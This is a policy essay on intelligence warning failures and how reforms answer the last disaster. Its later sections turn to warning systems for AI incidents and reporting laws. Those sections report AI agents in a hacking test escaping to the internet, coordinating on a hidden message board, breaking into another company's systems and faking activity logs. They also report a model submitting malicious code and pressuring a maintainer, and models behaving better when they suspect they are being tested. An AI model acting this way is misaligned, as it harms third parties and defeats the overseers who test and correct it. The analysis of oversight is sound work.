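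That office should have to answer every alarm in writing by a fixed date. It could act, ask for more evidence or explain why it was doing neither. The other agencies would still have to decide whether to speak up, but they would risk less because they would not have to handle the whole case themselves. Once they had spoken up, the office could not wait for another agency to respond.

The response can depend on how many agencies raise the alarm. With the figures in the table, an alarm from only one agency has about a 2% chance of being real. That would seldom justify mobilising an army, but it easily justifies searching old files or requesting new photographs. When two agencies raise the alarm, the chance is about 38%, which could justify sending ships to sea.

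Posner wanted a weaker office than this, with a coordinator who would make sure that the agencies exchanged views rather than tell them what to do. His worry about imposing one consensus is reasonable, and the responding office does not need the power to rewrite anyone's analysis. But it must be able to demand records and get a decision, or it could become as ineffective as the wartime Joint Intelligence Committee.

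Analysts who disagree with their own agency should also be able to send a dissent directly to the responding office, which would have to record it and reply. Garicano and Rayo describe subordinates who hide compromising information to protect a boss, because a boss who knows about a problem becomes answerable for it. Others, like Siman-Tov, write down their concerns and find that a superior will not forward them. Supervisors should not be able to block a dissent, and an honest dissent that proves wrong should not count against the analyst when they are considered for promotion.

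This would probably work better than relying on a unit whose job is to disagree. Israel still had such a unit when Hamas attacked in 2023. Colleagues can easily discount an objection from someone who is paid to object, but it is harder to dismiss one from the analyst who handles the evidence and believes the objection is right.

The responding office could share the common assumption too, and then the warning would go no further. Analysts would need a second place to send a dissent, perhaps a legislative committee with staff cleared to read secret material. Many dissents would be wrong, and if the office and the committee had too few people to read them properly, the good ones would be missed.

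## Why reforms fit the last disaster

After the surprise attack of 1973, Israel's Agranat Commission proposed intelligence reforms. Betts listed American counterparts to them in a footnote to *Analysis, War, and Decision*, including the director of central intelligence, the State Department's research bureau and the CIA. The United States had all three in October 1973 and still failed to foresee the attack. The proposals were a sensible response to the mistakes Israel had just made, but they offered less general protection than they seemed to.

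### How a disaster shapes the reform that follows

Political scientists call a sudden calamity a focusing event when it makes the public and officials pay more attention to a problem. Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as focusing events in *After Disaster*. Attention can rise sharply even if experts learn little. Specialists had considered large terrorist attacks on the United States for years before 9/11. The attacks changed the public's view of the risk, but Birkland thinks they told specialists little more about it (*Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, 2009).

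Attention to a disaster doesn't last. Birkland judged that the opportunity for major change after Hurricane Katrina had closed in little more than three years. So reformers have to move quickly, and they tend to use the ideas and suppliers already at hand. After 2001, for example, many defence contractors recast their existing work as "homeland security".

Investigators start from the disaster and work back through the decisions that led to it. This explains a single event well but gives them no reason to look for weaknesses that played no part in it. They then recommend fixes for the failures they found. Legislators pay for new posts, and the people who fill them build careers on the threat behind that disaster, so they have both the expertise and the motive to defend the funding.

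When a reform adds staff to work on one threat, fewer people are left to work on others unless the whole budget grows. Sometimes the work on other threats just misses out on the improvement. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), which examined the mistaken intelligence on Iraq's weapons, found that agencies shared information about terrorism much better than they had before 9/11. The change had not spread to intelligence on weapons proliferation, where the commission thought it was badly needed.

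Suppose a country faces twenty equally likely kinds of disaster. One of them happens, and the government builds a perfect defence against it, which cuts the total risk by 5%. But if the defence takes people away from preventing the other nineteen, and each of those becomes 6% more likely, the total risk is slightly higher than before.

But preparing for the last disaster can be reasonable if it was of an unusually likely kind. If that kind made up 30% of the total risk, defending against it would be worthwhile unless the other disasters became about 43% more likely. Al-Qaeda was still trying to attack American airliners in 2009, so it would have been foolish for the government to neglect airline security after 2001.

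### Why each cure brings a fault of its own

Betts listed six cures that people commonly propose after an intelligence failure. He thought each either took too much of leaders' time or created new problems while solving old ones.

| Cure | Problem it addresses | Problem it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the worst case | Analysts play down a threat | False alarms, which teach readers to stop listening |
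| Have several agencies argue their views | One view crowds out the rest | Leaders who are not experts must choose between experts |
| Appoint a devil's advocate | Nobody challenges the consensus | Colleagues discount objections from someone with a duty to object |
| Merge agencies | Evidence stays divided | Fewer independent judgements |
| Reward or punish analysts | Analysts are careless | Analysts hedge to avoid blame |
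| Train people to resist their own biases | Leaders see what they expect | Leaders have no time for the training |

A reform that addresses one intelligence failure can make another more likely. In October 1973, American officials disregarded signs of war in the Middle East because finished analysis had played down the possibility. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, according to a Senate committee that Betts cites, officials contributed to the failure by concentrating on the latest raw reports and neglecting the analysis. A rule telling officials to trust their analysts would have helped with Cyprus but made the mistake of 1973 more likely.

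Rules about secrecy have also gone back and forth. After the CIA officer Aldrich Ames turned out to be a Russian spy, overseers wanted fewer people to see information about secret operations, but after 9/11 they wanted agencies to share more (Betts's later book, as recounted in FAS 2007).

Physical defences can have the same problem. After 9/11 airlines fitted cockpit doors that an intruder could not force open. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

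Betts concluded that prudent reformers should make small changes. His examples are good evidence that no procedure will end intelligence failures, but they don't show that every reform does as much harm as good. Strong cockpit doors may well have prevented more deaths than they caused. A reform that halved the number of surprises would be a great success, even though each remaining surprise would look like proof that it had failed.

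### Too few connections, then too many

Many people summarised 9/11 as a failure to "connect the dots", although the phrase does not appear in the 9/11 Commission's report, according to a CIA reading guide. The WMD Commission then faulted analysts for almost the opposite mistake. In a national estimate of October 2002, the agencies had concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and had chemical and biological weapons, and they were wrong about nearly all of it.

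The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq accepted that it was reasonable to suspect Saddam Hussein, but criticized analysts for letting the suspicion become a presumption, so that they wanted proof that Iraq did *not* have weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, and most agencies decided that they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story, and by that reasoning almost any fact could support their theory.

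The president's daily briefings made the evidence look stronger than it was. They repeated reports on the same subject day after day, which gave the impression of many sources when there were very few. Nearly all the information about mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

The dates don't fit the idea that a post-9/11 reorganisation caused this error, although Financial Times' *A Perilous Dialogue of Pessimists* (2004) suggested that agencies under constant pressure never to miss a disaster will naturally emphasise the worst possibility. Congress passed the main intelligence reform two years after the October 2002 estimate, and the WMD Commission found that agencies had made most of the fundamental mistakes, and passed them on to policymakers, well before the estimate.

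The commission traced the error mainly to a surprise after the Gulf War of 1991. In November 1990 the agencies had judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the war they discovered that it had been much closer, and they were determined not to underestimate it again. The attacks of 9/11 reinforced this attitude. Iraq is therefore a good example of correcting for a past disaster, but the analysts were overcorrecting mainly for the surprise of 1991, and no law required them to do so.

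The 2004 Act was meant to address both failures. It created the DNI and provided for common standards of analysis and an ombudsman to protect analysts' independence. Agencies can share evidence and still judge it separately, though *Unintelligent Design* in The National Interest complains that the same people often call for both closer cooperation and less groupthink. The ombudsman is a weaker safeguard because, as Curlee and Feinberg note, the ombudsman answers to the same leaders who might pressure the analysts.

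The WMD Commission also saw a drawback in the new centres, which it thought were helping to separate experts on weapons and terrorism from experts on particular countries. A weapons specialist looking through technical reports was unlikely to ask whether Saddam was bluffing, while someone who knew Iraqi politics might have. Yet the commission also recommended more centres. A CIA-published review of Betts's book lists his objections to such centres, including less competition between analysts and new barriers to sharing information.

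### Homeland Security and Hurricane Katrina

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) helps states and cities prepare for disasters and recover from them. In 2003 it became part of the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which Congress had created in response to 9/11. Birkland argues that nothing about the attacks called for moving FEMA. The emergency services in New York and at the Pentagon had done reasonably well in terrible conditions. The FBI and the CIA, which had a much better chance of preventing an attack, stayed out of the department, but FEMA was politically weaker and could not resist.

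The Department of Homeland Security moved FEMA's preparedness work to a separate office. Federal grants paid for equipment to deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and for a time the rules split part of the money equally among the states, whatever their risk. A new national response plan was only months old when Katrina reached the Gulf Coast in August 2005. Forecasters had given tactical warning of where and when the storm would arrive, but governments at every level responded badly.

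There is fairly strong evidence that the reform contributed. CBS News' *Terror Eclipsed Disaster Prep* quotes the department's inspector general, whose office produced *A Performance Review of FEMA's Disaster Management Activities* (2006), as concluding that preparation for terrorism had "overshadowed" preparation for natural hazards. Additional views in the Senate committee's report, *Hurricane Katrina*, record that FEMA's director, Michael Brown, told President Bush after the Asian tsunami of 2004 that the agency could not respond to a catastrophe of that size. Brown had an obvious reason to claim he had given this warning once people were blaming him. But the report's chapter on the agency, *The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA)*, found that people had repeatedly told FEMA and DHS about the causes of many of the failures long before the storm.

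FEMA's decline had begun earlier, though. The Bush administration ended Project Impact, a programme that helped communities reduce damage from future disasters, and by mid-2001 the agency was already focused more on response than on prevention. Birkland also concedes that Katrina might have overwhelmed even the better-run FEMA of the 1990s. New Orleans did not carry out its own emergency plan. The reform probably made a bad response worse, but we can't measure by how much without a comparable disaster.

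Congress returned the preparedness work to FEMA in 2006 and left the agency inside the department. A speaker in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 109-974* had argued for this arrangement because it kept disaster officials close to the Coast Guard, which carries out rescues. That seems a reasonable compromise. Separating the people who prepare from those who respond was probably a bigger mistake than putting them under the wrong department.

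### COVID-19 and the attack on the Capitol

COVID-19 was not a strategic surprise. In January 2019, the director of national intelligence had warned Congress that a pandemic could cause death and disability on a massive scale. That October, organisations including the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security held an exercise in which a new coronavirus spread around the world. Dahl points out that such warnings were of limited use to officials, since the January testimony also covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and environmental change.

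Specific warning came late. Chinese officials held back reports in the first weeks. The virus was probably spreading in some American communities by late January or early February 2020, at levels too low for the surveillance systems to detect. At his first intelligence briefing on the virus, on 23 January, President Trump heard that it did not seem very deadly. By 7 February he was telling a journalist privately that it was deadlier than severe flu, but he did not act accordingly.

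The reforms after 9/11 seem to have caused little of this delay. Dahl found that the intelligence agencies shared what they had fairly well from early January, perhaps partly because of the reforms. Detection was mostly the job of medical systems, many of which governments had strengthened after the SARS and Ebola outbreaks. Other countries were also slow, including Canada, whose automated system for spotting outbreaks appears to have been inactive in the preceding months. Dahl gives no evidence that heavy spending on counterterrorism explains the delay, though it may lead a government to spend too little on disease.

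The attack of 6 January 2021 was much closer to what the counterterrorism system was supposed to detect. Supporters of President Trump broke into the US Capitol to stop Congress from certifying his election defeat. Three days earlier, the Capitol Police's intelligence unit had written that "Congress itself is the target". On 5 January the FBI's office in Norfolk, Virginia, reported online posts calling for "war" in Washington. A joint task force, the kind of body the government had expanded after 9/11, got the Norfolk report to the Capitol Police that evening, but their chief later said he had never seen it.

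The 2004 Act fixed the failure of 2001, which was not combining foreign and domestic evidence about foreign terrorists, but it left the handling of purely domestic threats much as it was. The Act excluded intelligence that concerned only domestic terrorists from the National Counterterrorism Center's duties, and the FBI kept that work. This division predated the Act, and Congress had good reasons to keep an intelligence centre from studying Americans' politics.

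A more recent correction may have done more harm. In the summer of 2020, critics accused the DHS intelligence office of collecting too much on protesters and journalists in Portland, Oregon. The department's inspector general found in 2022 that some staff had become hesitant to report after the criticism, and that the office had identified threats before 6 January 2021 but issued no intelligence product about them.

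### What airlines and rocket operators have learned

Some organisations do learn from failure. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) studied accidents and incidents at American commercial airlines from 1983 to 1997. They measured learning by whether an airline's later accident rate fell, after allowing for other influences. Airlines learned more when their earlier mishaps had varied causes, though this was mainly true of specialist airlines. Madsen and Desai (2010) studied organisations that launch rockets into orbit, using records that go back to 1957. They found that these organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and forgot the lessons of failure more slowly.

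Flying has become much safer over the decades. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, calculated in 2020 that airlines worldwide had one passenger death for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 and one for every 7.9 million in 2008–2017. Accident investigators deserve only part of the credit, because engines and navigation also improved. But it is hard to believe that flying would have become more than twenty times safer if reforms usually did as much harm as good.

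These findings are a serious objection to general pessimism about reform. They are less encouraging for strategic warning, because airlines and launch operators get far more feedback. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company's rockets fail 10% of the time. It changes its procedures and then has 10 failures in its next 200 launches, when the old failure rate would have led it to expect 20. That result is about 28 times as likely if the change halved the failure rate as if it did nothing. A country that suffers a major surprise attack once every twenty years on average would need 400 years for a comparable test, since that is how long it would take to expect 20 attacks.

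Engineers also usually find out within minutes that a launch has failed, and they have recordings to study. They don't face an adversary, such as a terrorist group, that might read the accident report and choose another way to cause a failure. Competition also removes some of the worst performers. *Implementing Change* (Zegart, 2011) notes that more than half a million American businesses fail every year, while government agencies seldom face the threat of closure.

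Natural disasters fall somewhere in between. Birkland found better preparation in California, Florida and North Carolina, which have had a lot of practice. According to *Lessons of Disaster* (2007), a review of another of his books, he separates learning from mere policy change. The Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland* summarises his model of learning as dependent on experience accumulated over many events. An inquiry into a single surprise attack has little such experience to draw on. The airline finding suggests that such an inquiry should at least study several failures with different causes, along with near misses and false alarms.

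### Designing for an unfamiliar disaster

A government can define a warning office's duties by function, such as combining evidence or following up an alarm, rather than by type of threat. Dahl's proposals after COVID-19 included both kinds of office. He wanted to turn the small National Center for Medical Intelligence into an independent national centre, which would mostly help with another disease. He also wanted to restore the National Intelligence Officer for Warning, a post that the government had abolished several years earlier and that could have dealt with any threat.

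Emergency planners have long used a similar "all-hazards" approach, because people need rescue, shelter and working telephones after either a bombing or a flood. The approach works less well for detection. The early signs of an epidemic have little in common with those of a terrorist plot, and an office that watches for every threat may not know enough about any one of them. It seems best to leave detection to specialists and give the general office the work that follows. The general office must also be free to accept a warning that fits no existing category. If an American office could report only on AI-enabled cyberattacks, a major focus of US AI policy in 2026, it would have no duty to pass on evidence that a company was losing control of a model.

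Exercises can make up for some of the missing experience, but predicting the right disaster is not enough. The coronavirus exercise of October 2019 very closely resembled the pandemic that followed, and officials were still unprepared. Organisers should choose scenarios that participants have not rehearsed, and someone should have a deadline for fixing each problem the exercise reveals.

They can also test single steps cheaply. An exercise team could give a realistic report to a randomly chosen office 20 times a year and record whether the report reached an official with the power to act, and how quickly. If 12 of the 20 reports got through in the year before a change and 18 in the year after, that would be useful evidence within two years. The tests could not show whether a president would act on a real warning, but they would probably have caught a problem like the one with the Norfolk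 report.

Governments should also review their warning systems on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Betts expected reforms to weaken over time, so reviewers could check whether people still carry out the duties that the last reform created, and which threats have fewer staff working on them than they did then. Without a recent disaster, however, agencies can easily ignore the findings. Intelligence officials told the WMD Commission that their agencies had an almost perfect record of resisting outside recommendations. The head of each agency should therefore have to accept or reject every recommendation in writing before the legislature approves the next budget.

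Protection against dangers that have not struck lately is also easy to cut. PREDICT, an American programme begun in 2009, searched the world for animal viruses that could infect people and cause pandemics. Its funding ended in September 2019.

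## How warning signs leave an AI company

Most of the evidence about a dangerous AI system starts out inside the company that built it. The company's staff run the tests, read the alerts and decide whom to tell. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing a group of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI took nine days to realise that its agents were responsible, although some of its staff had seen signs of trouble weeks before the break-in.

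### What a warning office would watch

Jen Easterly led the US government's cybersecurity agency from 2021 to 2025. In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), she proposes that officials regularly examine incidents, near misses and newly discovered capabilities, including those of foreign models. A fuller list would add model theft, misuse by customers and how quickly AI takes over AI research. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) warns that AI could improve extremely fast once it fully automates that research.

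| Sign | Who would probably see it first | Kind of warning |
|---|---|---|
| A model shows a dangerous ability in a test | The company or an outside tester | Strategic |
| AI does a fast-growing share of a company's research | The company | Strategic |
| An agent tries to get past a restriction but does no harm (a near miss) | The company | Usually strategic |
| Someone steals a model | The company or an intelligence agency | Strategic, because it shows what the thief could do but not when |
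| A customer uses a model to prepare an attack | The company | Tactical |
| An agent breaks into another organisation | The company or the victim | Tactical |

One event can give both tactical and strategic warning. Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026) reports that in September 2025 Anthropic concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using its Claude model to try to break into technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. This finding gave the targets tactical warning and everyone else strategic warning that such attacks had become practical.

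Grabo judged an indicator by how rarely it appears when nothing is wrong. By that standard, cheating by a model is a weak sign, because OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident calls such behaviour a common problem in training and testing. Agents in separate tests working together, or an agent taking control of a company's internal systems, should be much rarer. But nobody can estimate how often these signs come before a catastrophe, since there has been no AI catastrophe to study. Normal behaviour also changes much faster than it did for the Soviet navy, because companies release new models every few months.

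### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym with some safeguards switched off, to measure what its models could do. An experimental model that OpenAI never meant to sell did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of a commercial model, also took part. The agents were looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI's report gives most of the dates below.

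| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Testing and training continued |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and OpenAI's responders traced it to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After a second alert, responders found that an intruder had administrator control of an internal service | They shut the service down and made repairs; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
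| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face detected an intrusion that had begun on 11 July | It removed the intruder and rebuilt the affected machines |
| 16 July | Hugging Face knew that an AI had attacked it, but not whose | It told the public and law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face | It asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| 19 July | A third alert reached OpenAI's security staff | They investigated but saw no link to Hugging Face |
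| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among files its agents had saved | It contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same event |
| 21 July | | OpenAI told the public |

Accounts differ slightly on the dates. Fortune (2026) dates the attack from 9 July, after the agents had reached the internet but before they got into Hugging Face. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face on 16 July.

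Hugging Face found the break-in before OpenAI did. KQED reports that Hugging Face also stopped the attack by itself, days before OpenAI made the connection. OpenAI (2026) said in its first announcement that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally, which is true only of what the agents did on OpenAI's own systems.

The early signs resemble those of 2001, except that a single company held them all and no law stopped its teams from sharing them. One team had seen the agents' message board in May, and responders saw it again in June. Yet in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or understand why it mattered. They fixed the weaknesses they had found but did not address the larger pattern of agents working together to get out.

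The test also made the signs harder to interpret. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, so an alert about hacking could look like evidence that the test was working. Egypt's yearly exercises similarly gave Israeli analysts in 1973 an innocent explanation for most of what they saw, although Egypt intended to deceive them and OpenAI's test was genuine.

Hugging Face and OpenAI each had part of the evidence. Hugging Face had a record of the attack, and its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI had three sets of alerts and the agents' saved files. The companies were in touch on 17 July, but OpenAI asked only whether it was a victim. They found the connection three days later by comparing specific login details, two of which Hugging Face had already cancelled.

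OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be right, but people had already received alerts in June and July without stopping the tests for long. Two other changes seem more useful. OpenAI is specifying who may stop a test. It also now expects staff to pause the activity behind a serious alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, whereas the on-call staff on 27 June seem to have needed a reason to stop.

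Outsiders have not checked most of this account. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered the message board and 700 had joined the attack, according to Mission Local. But OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excludes the sighting in May and the discovery of 20 July. They also agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated and responded. The inquiries into Pearl Harbor and 9/11 spent much of their effort on establishing who knew what and when. The public still depends mainly on OpenAI for that information in this case.

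### The cases reported afterwards

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to examine its own recent hacking tests. According to Small Wars Journal, Anthropic found three cases in which its models had reached the internet from a test and entered the systems of three organisations without permission. Meta also reported unauthorised behaviour, as did Frontier Security, a company using a Chinese model. Anthropic apparently had the evidence of its three cases in its records but did not look for it until OpenAI's announcement. This is a good argument for circulating news of an incident quickly, before anyone fully understands it.

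OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all worked with the same Israeli start-up, which may have left a testing environment connected to the internet by mistake. If so, the three companies shared a weakness that none could easily have recognised alone. An office that received reports from all three might have noticed the common supplier. The start-up's mistake would not explain the Hugging Face break-in, for which OpenAI's report gives a different cause.

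In July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The model also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. A government had the evidence first because it was running the test.

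More cases came out later, and companies did not volunteer all of them. Mission Local describes a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the Hugging Face attack. Talk Fuse's *California sues OpenAI over alleged safety failures and seeks reforms* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI has acknowledged 80 incidents involving lost control of its models. That figure comes from one side of a lawsuit, and it is unclear how serious most of the incidents were.

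### Where the law sends a report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI companies to report some incidents. New York and Illinois have passed laws inspired by it, and the European Union's AI Act includes a separate reporting duty.

| Law | What a company must report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from a stolen or altered model, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (in an imminent danger, the police or another public safety agency) |
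| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incidents at developers with annual revenue above $500 million | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU, AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents, such as death, serious harm to health or property, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

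*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) gives the New York deadline and revenue threshold, and describes Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, as similar. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026). Auditors could find warning signs that a company had overlooked or decided not to report.

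The Hugging Face intrusion, the best-documented warning of the year, did not trigger California's AI law, SB 53. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had been hurt, so only the law's rule on deception might have applied. That rule, set out in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, the text of SB 53, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The rule excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it.

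The official's reading is open to question. According to Mission Local's summary of the METR report, agents faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. Whether the deception also showed a greater risk of catastrophe is a matter of judgement, and a company deciding whether to report would make that judgement first. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

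A shorter deadline alone would have made little difference. On 20 July OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, and it told the public the next day, well within either state's limit. It lost time earlier, when its staff had seen strange behaviour and had no duty to report it. If a law had covered the near miss of 27 June, a 72-hour deadline would have given officials a report by 30 June, eleven days before the agents got into Hugging Face. With a 15-day deadline, the company could have waited until 12 July, when the agents were already inside.

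A near-miss rule would bring in many more reports, most of them about nothing serious. But even if several large companies each had as many incidents as California attributes to OpenAI, there would be only a few hundred reports. That seems manageable for a small staff, and much better than learning about the pattern from a victim.

SB 53 also has a channel for strategic warning. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They normally do this every three months, according to Cal OES's filing page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, but can set another reasonable schedule. These summaries could be valuable, since the model that did most of the damage in July was for internal use only. But a company that has not recognised a risk will have no assessment of it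 to summarise.

An incident report can be very short. Inside Global Tech (2025) lists four items for a report: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. That is enough to alert an official, but it probably wouldn't show that two companies have had the same problem.

California's office may send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but it does not have to share them with anyone. The California Legislature told it to consider the risks to trade secrets and security before it does. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish anonymised summaries, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. These could show whether incidents are becoming more common, but an outside reader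 could not use them to connect two reports about the same supplier. In Europe, Article 55 places duties on the companies but does not require the AI Office to pass reports on.

In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face reported different parts of one event to different recipients. On 6 July, OpenAI told the maker of its compromised internal service about a software flaw. Hugging Face told law enforcement about an attack by an unidentified AI. OpenAI later told Hugging Face, its own board's safety committee, and the owners of other services that its agents had used. None of these recipients was responsible for asking about the other parts of the event.

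From January 2027, a company could have to report a deadlier incident to California, New York, Illinois and the EU, while the victims went to the police. The same few large companies would report to all three states, so each state could compare one company's reports with another's. But each state might expect another to make the comparison, as in the volunteer's dilemma. No federal law requires the states to send the reports to Washington or to one another. The states also would not automatically see what a victim had told the police or what the British institute had found in its tests.

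Officials and companies have since called for stronger rules. OpenAI wants California to toughen SB 53 (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules that revive parts of a bill he vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Two months later, his office announced the next steps toward mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Scott Wiener, who wrote both the vetoed bill and SB 53, believes the earlier bill would have covered the July attack. He was running for Congress when he said so, but the vetoed bill did require outside audits, which SB 53 left out.

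### How AI differs from an enemy attack

A government can photograph an enemy's bases without permission, but it needs a law or a company's consent to read that company's test records. Mission Local reports that members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI after the July attack and got little. Officials without the records can easily get basic facts wrong. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's office wrote in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a press release for a group of 15 states, that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model. OpenAI says only a small number of its own staff ever used it.

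Companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet. Other companies' lawyers will have noticed that California sued OpenAI less than four months after it disclosed the attack. Disclosure can also frighten customers and help competitors. Companies sometimes disclose incidents anyway. OpenAI published a detailed report, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed cases that outsiders might never have found. But Hugging Face had already made the break-in public and was investigating it, so the July case is not a good test of whether a company would report something only its own staff knew.

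Much of the evidence and argument about AI is public, while Cold War analysts worked largely from secret reports. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter calling for slower development, and a UN scientific panel published a brief on the July attack. Public evidence makes strategic warning easier to give, because officials can learn that many experts are worried without a security clearance. It may also make the warning easier to dismiss, because the argument is already familiar. Public debate helps much less with tactical warning, which depends on alerts and records that companies keep private.

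A model may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. When the UK institute later replayed its July scenario with newer Claude models, they attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. The institute therefore could not conclude that the models would behave as well in real use.

As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model would attack outsiders in real use, and that a test would expose such a model 80% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 2%. But if a dangerous model recognises the test 90% of the time and then behaves well, the test would expose it only 8% of the time, and a pass would lower the chance of danger only to about 9%. Enemy armies also hide their preparations, but they seldom know exactly when someone is photographing them.

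Some differences make warning easier. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the agents, and analysed them in hours with the help of an AI model. Companies can also respond to some warnings with little disruption. A government that believes an enemy may attack has to mobilise forces and perhaps keep them ready for months, while OpenAI could have paused a hacking test on 27 June, which would have delayed some research. A company can therefore reasonably act on much weaker evidence during a test than a general would need before calling up reserves. However, stopping a model is far more disruptive once millions of customers depend on it.

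The military comparison works better for theft and misuse, because those dangers involve people with plans. A group that wants to steal a model has to find a way in, and a group that wants to use one for an attack has to choose targets and gather tools. Analysts can list those steps and look for them much as Grabo did, with the help of intelligence agencies that already watch some of the same groups.

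## Which government offices would warn of an AI catastrophe

In December 2026, an AI company that saw signs of a catastrophe could report them to at least half a dozen federal offices. Most had taken on their AI duties, or gained a new chief for them, since June. Some also had new names because President Trump had replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in September (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026).

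### The June order on hacking

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gives most of the work to the NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks.

They had 60 days to devise a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting CISA and several White House officials. A developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Taking part is voluntary, and the order does not authorise any compulsory licensing or approval.

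The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, points out that this leaves gaps if developers decline to take part, if the criteria cover too few models or if the review is too short. Because the 30-day review comes before a release, it could also miss models like the experimental one that did most of the damage to Hugging Face in July, which OpenAI never meant to sell. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development is covered, but it doesn't have to.

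The Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, with help from the NSA, CISA and any companies that wanted to join. It is supposed to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and distribute repairs. This is a kind of fusion, but only for software flaws. On 6 July, four days after the clearinghouse was due, OpenAI told the maker of its compromised internal service about a flaw. Even if the clearinghouse had been working and had received that report, its staff would have learned about the flaw but perhaps not about the agents that had used it.

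Three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which is mainly meant to get AI to soldiers and intelligence officers faster. According to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), the memorandum calls for "deep, proactive" ties between AI companies and several agencies, including the FBI, ODNI and the national cyber director's staff. The secretaries of defense and energy, the DNI and the NSA's director must also help companies protect their models and data centres.

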